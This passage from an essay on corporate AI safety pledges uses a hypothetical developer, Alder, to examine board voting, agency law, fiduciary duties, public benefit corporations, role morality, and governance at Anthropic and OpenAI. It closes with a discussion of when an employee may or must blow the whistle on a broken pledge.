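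Alder can avoid the problem by giving up the last requirement. The board votes on the threshold and on the safeguards, and the policy determines what Alder does given those votes. Alder then pauses, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. This also supports List and Pettit against the sceptics, because Alder's conclusion is no longer simply what most of its directors conclude.

Voting on the premises also changes how often the board makes each kind of mistake. Suppose each director independently has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly. A majority of the three then gets a given question right about 78% of the time. If a pause is needed, a board voting on the premises must get both questions right, which happens 61% of the time. In a direct vote, each director has only a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) of favouring a pause, and the chance that a majority does is also about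 49%. But if the model has crossed the threshold and the safeguards are adequate, voting on the premises leads to a needless pause 17% of the time, compared with 11% for a direct vote. For a pledge meant to prevent disasters, a few more needless pauses are worth accepting to miss fewer necessary ones.

Directors can manipulate this procedure. Director 2, who thinks a pause would be pointless, could falsely deny that the model had crossed the threshold. That question would then fail by two votes to one, and Alder would not pause. Alder can make this harder by asking directors for written reasons, or by giving each question to different experts. It could also require a unanimous vote to proceed, but then one stubborn director could stop every release.

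OpenAI's safety framework also separates the question of whether a model has reached a threshold from whether the safeguards are sufficient. Its Safety Advisory Group considers a report on each. When OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model had met the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, outsiders could see the answer to the first question by itself. But OpenAI's final decision belongs to a single leader, who could accept both findings and still proceed.

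### Whose word binds the company?

An engineer tells a job applicant over coffee that Alder will never release a model without an outside report. If Alder had published no pledge, would her words commit the company?

Lawyers would ask whether she had authority. A company gives **actual authority** when it tells someone they may act for it. It creates **apparent authority** when its own conduct leads outsiders to reasonably believe that someone may act for it. In *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), a property company's director hired architects while acting as its managing director. The board had never appointed him to that post, but it knew what he was doing and allowed it, so the company had to pay the architects.

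People cannot create apparent authority just by saying that they have authority. In *Armagas v Mundogas* (1986), a shipping company's chartering manager falsely said that his superiors had approved an unusual three-year deal. The other side knew that he could not normally agree to such a deal alone. The House of Lords held that the company was not bound, because the other side had only the manager's own word that he had permission.

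The applicant should therefore ask what Alder did to make the engineer's words look official. Alder has committed itself if it sent her to recruit staff and gave her a script about outside reports, but not if she was only giving her opinion. Many cases fall between these, including the assurances that Anthropic employees gave about its policy in private and on internet forums. One researcher's comment does not bind Anthropic, but a company is in much the same position as the board in *Freeman* if it knows its staff are repeatedly giving the same assurance, benefits from it in recruitment, and doesn't correct it.

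The engineer is answerable too. She cannot make Alder wait for the tester. But if the applicant took the job because she vouched for the company, she should tell him when she learns the policy is changing.

If a sales manager releases the model on 1 June without asking anyone, then on French's account the release may not be Alder's decision. Alder has still failed to do what it promised, because its pledge to keep the model off the market included controlling its own staff. Board approval would make the release authorised but not necessarily justified, because the board cannot give up a claim that belongs to the hospitals.

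### Does new management inherit old pledges?

New managers often feel free of their predecessors' promises. Pfeiffer Co.'s new president halved Anna Feinberg's pension, treating it as a gift from an earlier board, but the court disagreed. The same issue arises when governments change. Federico Tinoco seized power in Costa Rica in 1917 and fell two years later, and the restored government cancelled his contracts. In 1923 the arbitrator, US Chief Justice William Howard Taft, held that Tinoco's government could bind the country. The British claims failed for other reasons, such as a bank having paid out money knowing that Tinoco would take it abroad for himself.

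New managers also benefit from the pledge. If hospitals chose Alder and engineers joined it because it waited for outside reports, a new chief executive inherits those customers and staff. She cannot fairly keep them while disowning the promise that attracted them.

A new leader can use any way out of a pledge that her predecessors had, such as a stated right to revise it, a release, or a grave emergency. Being new does not give her an extra one. If she had no way out, she could seriously complain that people who have left were running the company forever. She is freer to change an ordinary policy that nobody had reason to treat as a promise.

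A company that buys a model may not be legally bound by the seller's pledge. If Birch merges with Alder, the combined company normally takes on Alder's legal obligations. If Birch buys only the model and the computers, it usually does not, unless there is fraud or Birch merely continues the old business under a new name. Selling the model does not release Alder from its moral obligation. If Alder sells an untested model to a company that will release it the next day, it has made its own promise impossible to keep. It should make the buyer accept the pledge as a condition of the sale.

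### "My duty to shareholders required it"

Suppose Alder's chair says the directors' duty to shareholders left them no choice about the June release. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires directors to inform themselves before deciding (the duty of care) and to put the interests of the company and its shareholders ahead of their own (the duty of loyalty). Under the **business judgment rule**, courts presume that directors met these duties and rarely question a decision they made honestly and on proper information.

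Directors therefore have a great deal of freedom. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder in the Chicago Cubs complained that the baseball club was losing money because its president, Philip Wrigley, refused to install lights for night games. Wrigley was said to think baseball was a daytime sport and to worry about the neighbourhood. An Illinois court dismissed the case because the shareholder had not alleged fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. Alder has the same freedom to wait six weeks to keep its word, so a chair who says that the law required the release is usually describing his own preference.

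Shareholders are also entitled only to what remains after a company meets its obligations. Few people think directors must stop paying suppliers whenever they could do so without penalty.

The duty is more demanding when a board sells the company. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports the law professor Stavros Gadinis's example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Gadinis says the price was so far above the advisers' valuation that the directors would have breached their duty by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum. A board that has not decided to sell arguably has more freedom, but less than Wrigley had in deciding whether to install lights.

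### The fiduciary out and *Omnicare*

A board that agrees to a merger usually promises to recommend it to shareholders and not to look for other buyers. It also normally insists on a **fiduciary-out clause**, which lets it withdraw if a better offer arrives and its duty to shareholders requires it to consider that offer. If the board withdraws, the original buyer often receives a fee. The clause is an escape clause in the ordinary sense, since both sides know about it from the start and the buyer can adjust its price.

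*Omnicare v. NCS Healthcare* (2003) concerned a merger agreement without an effective fiduciary out, a clause that lets a board withdraw when its duty to shareholders requires it. NCS, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, was close to insolvency. A rival, Omnicare, had offered to buy its assets in bankruptcy, which would have left the shareholders with nothing. Genesis, another company, then offered a merger worth about $1.60 a share. It required the NCS board to put the merger to a vote even if the board stopped recommending it, and required two executives who controlled most of the votes to promise them to Genesis. Omnicare made a higher but conditional offer just before the board signed in July 2002, and later made a firm offer of $3.50 a share, but by then the promised votes guaranteed that the Genesis merger would be approved.

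The Delaware Supreme Court blocked the Genesis merger by three votes to two. The majority held that the directors had a continuing duty to shareholders and no power to guarantee that a deal would close without keeping an effective way out. Genesis could not enforce terms that stopped the board from doing its duty.

Chief Justice Veasey and Justice Steele dissented. NCS had long searched for a rescuer, and Genesis had threatened to leave unless it got a firm commitment. The dissenters thought the board had chosen carefully between a certain deal and possibly no deal, and that judges should assess that choice by what directors knew in July. They also warned that if boards cannot make firm promises, some buyers will never make an offer, and shareholders will be worse off. Lawyers later found ways to avoid the ruling's effect, for example by having controlling shareholders approve a merger in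 writing soon after the board signs it.

The majority's reasoning gives Alder's chair some support, because it shows that directors cannot promise away every duty they have. But the case concerned a sale of the whole company, on which shareholders had a right to vote. Alder's pledge is more like the loans, leases and supply contracts that companies sign every day without a fiduciary out, and that still bind them when a better opportunity comes along.

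The dissent explains why a firm promise is valuable. Genesis made its offer because NCS gave up its freedom to change its mind, and hospitals trusted Alder for a similar reason. If Alder's directors believed they might have to put shareholders first, they could have written, "The board may suspend this pledge if its duty to shareholders requires it." Readers would have trusted the pledge less, which is a good reason not to let the directors add those words now.

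### What does a public benefit corporation change?

Anthropic and OpenAI are both **public benefit corporations**, companies whose charters commit them to a public purpose as well as profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, describes a duty to balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

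Directors of such a company cannot truthfully claim that the law required them to consider only shareholders. They may accept a lower profit to keep a safety pledge, and have stronger legal ground for doing so than Wrigley had. This matters more now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, because the company will be asking investors for patience while it spends billions of dollars (The Irish Times, *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, 2026).

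But the people at risk gain no right to enforce the balance. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form does not make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders". Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over the balance, and the law protects any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could approve. A hospital that relied on a pledge cannot sue over the balance unless it owns enough shares.

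The form also lets a board that breaks a pledge offer a new excuse, that humanity's long-term benefit required it. This sounds nobler than a need for revenue and is harder to check. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. A specific pledge is useful then because it settles in advance part of what the board would otherwise have to weigh. If the board can reconsider everything later, the pledge adds nothing to the charter.

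Reporting may help a little. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes in the foreword to the company's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) that "we owe the public an honest accounting of our work". Acknowledging this obligation makes it harder to treat the public as mere spectators. But a company that reports on itself against its own definition of success is still judging its own performance.

### Can a role make it permissible?

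Alder's chair might argue on moral rather than legal grounds that he would keep his word as a private person, but that a director has a different job. The philosopher Arthur Applbaum examined such defences in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999). One of his examples is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who beheaded people for the king, then the king himself, and then the revolution's enemies. Applbaum imagines Sanson arguing that he was not a murderer because he was only carrying out the duties of a useful profession.

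Part of this defence redescribes the act. Sanson "executes" where others would kill, and a lawyer who misleads a jury is "representing a client". Applbaum replies that the old description still applies, so the lawyer is still deceiving the jury, whatever the profession calls it. He concludes that institutions ordinarily cannot make it morally permissible to do what would be wrong without them. Alder's chair may have "exercised his fiduciary judgment", but he also broke a promise to people who were counting on it.

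Defenders of role morality point to the division of labour. A criminal trial may reach the truth more often if each lawyer argues for one side, and perhaps an economy works best if directors look after shareholders while governments protect everyone else. Rawls's batter, who may not ask for a fourth strike, is also bound by the rules of his position. But the batter's opponents agreed to play, whereas the hospitals and their patients never agreed that Alder's directors could ignore a pledge made to them. The division of labour also fails if governments don't protect everyone else, and companies often make safety pledges because governments have not yet made rules.

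Roles still matter because they can create duties, and the chair owes shareholders care that a stranger does not. Roles can also limit what a person is allowed to decide, so a junior engineer may not hold back the model on her own authority. And people can agree in advance to what a role involves, as boxers agree to being hit. None of this frees a director from responsibility for the promise. His duty to shareholders is one reason to be weighed among others, and Alder accepted what it would lose by waiting when it made the pledge.

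### Do people judge companies more leniently?

In Uriel Haran's experiments, reported in *A Person–Organization Discontinuity in Contract Perception* (2013), people tended to see a breach of contract by an individual as a moral failing and a breach by an organisation as a legitimate business decision. Haran attributed the difference to people being more inclined to treat an individual's contract as a promise.

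If people are lenient because they see a contract as mere business, they may not be as lenient with a company that says "Hold us to it" about safety. The experiments measured what people think of a breach, not whether it wrongs anyone. Customers who expect less of companies may rely on them less and so lose less from a breach, but a company that has worked to raise their expectations cannot benefit from low expectations.

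People can also be harsher on companies than on individuals. Valerie Hans and David Ermann (1989) asked students to judge a case in which toxic waste injured workers who were clearing a site. Some read that a Mr Jones had hired the workers, and others that the Jones Corporation had. The students held the corporation to a higher standard for the same conduct, perhaps because they expected it to know more about the danger. People might therefore tolerate a company's breach of a safety pledge at first but become much angrier if someone gets hurt.

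### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI?

The table compares Anthropic's current policy with OpenAI's April 2025 framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Who assesses the risk?** | In-house experts, with comments from colleagues and usually from outsiders | The Safety Advisory Group |
| **Who decides?** | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates |
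| **Who can check the decision?** | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which learn of it promptly; the trust can demand outside review | A board committee, which can review it; the board can reverse it |
| **Who approves changes to the rules?** | The board, after consulting the trust | The chief executive or designee, on the group's recommendation |

At both companies, then, executives make the routine decisions. OpenAI writes in its framework that its leaders can decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which has no power to "filibuster". Those leaders also appoint the group's chair and its members, who serve for one year at a time. A member who often recommends delay could lose the appointment. The board's power to reverse a decision is a stronger check, but only if the board hears of the decision before the model is released.

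Anthropic gives its board more control over the rules, since executives cannot change the policy alone. But the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and an executive who can interpret a rule generously may not need to change it. The officer also helps approve development and release, proposes amendments, and is one of the people who receive complaints that the company has broken the policy. Even an honest officer would find it difficult to do all these jobs impartially. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting staff complain to other people and by commissioning an outside check of its procedures about once a year.

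The Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closest to an outside guardian of the pledge. Its five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and according to the company's registration statement, it generally elects and removes a majority of the board. That majority depends partly on the founders. Ortutay reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself, while other shareholders elect three more, with the founders holding 50.1% of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but a committee that the founders are expected to control must consent to that director's appointment or removal. In a dispute with the founders, the trust can therefore count on replacing only three directors, one short of a majority. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) adds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

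The trust also exists mainly to choose directors. Anthropic's policy requires the trust's approval of a risk report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on other developers' risks, and the board need only consult the trust about amendments. The policy therefore gave the trust no veto when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. If the trust had held a veto and had agreed to the change for published reasons, Anthropic could have answered much of the complaint that it released itself from the pledge.

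OpenAI's arrangements may change when it finishes rewriting its framework. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this. The dispute matters because a right to review decisions is of little use without staff to review them.

Alder could do better by making its pledge harder to suspend than to keep. Its safety director could hold a model back alone. Only the board could allow a release without the outside report, and it would first have to record separate votes on the danger and the safeguards and get the consent of a trustee whom no executive could dismiss. None of these people could free Alder from its obligations to the hospitals, but a departure they all approved would be much less likely to be a pretext.

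### What may an employee do, and what must she do?

On 28 May an Alder engineer learns that the model will go out on 1 June without the report. She should first find out whether this would breach the pledge, since the board may have approved an exception or read the pledge differently. In February 2026, Anthropic added a provision to its reporting policy that lets staff make informal inquiries about a possible violation before filing a complaint. OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation.

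If she still thinks Alder is breaking its pledge, she may report it internally. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports, promises to protect people who make them, and sends the board an update every quarter. A complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer must be able to reach a director. Anthropic also says it will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI's framework lets any employee raise a concern and commits the company to investigating it appropriately. These promises are also pledges, so an employee who suspects the company of breaking one pledge has to trust it to keep others.

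Employees who report outside the company have some legal protection. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so breaking the framework can be illegal as well as wrong. The law protects employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they reasonably report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, to the state's attorney general or federal authorities. It does not protect every employee or every disclosure, and it does not list journalists among the outside recipients.

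Under a well-known test from the philosopher Richard De George, an employee *may* go public if the product threatens serious harm, she has told her immediate superior, and she has then tried the other internal channels, including the board if necessary. She *must* go public only if she also has evidence that would convince an impartial outsider and good reason to think that speaking out will prevent the harm. The last two conditions are there so that people aren't obliged to ruin their careers for nothing.

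Michael Davis objected in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that this test overlooks why insiders feel obliged to speak. They have often helped do what they object to. On his view, the duty comes from complicity in a serious wrong, even if speaking out would prevent no harm. An engineer who built the release system would then have more reason to speak than a colleague who overheard the plan.

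With four days left, Alder's engineer may not have time to try every channel. She can go straight to a director, and De George's conditions should be relaxed if waiting would make a warning useless. If the report is merely late and nobody is in danger, a complaint to the board is probably enough, and she has no duty to make it public. She may refuse to press the button herself. If her manager asks her to tell hospitals that an outside tester has approved the model, she must refuse, because the lie would be hers as well as Alder's.
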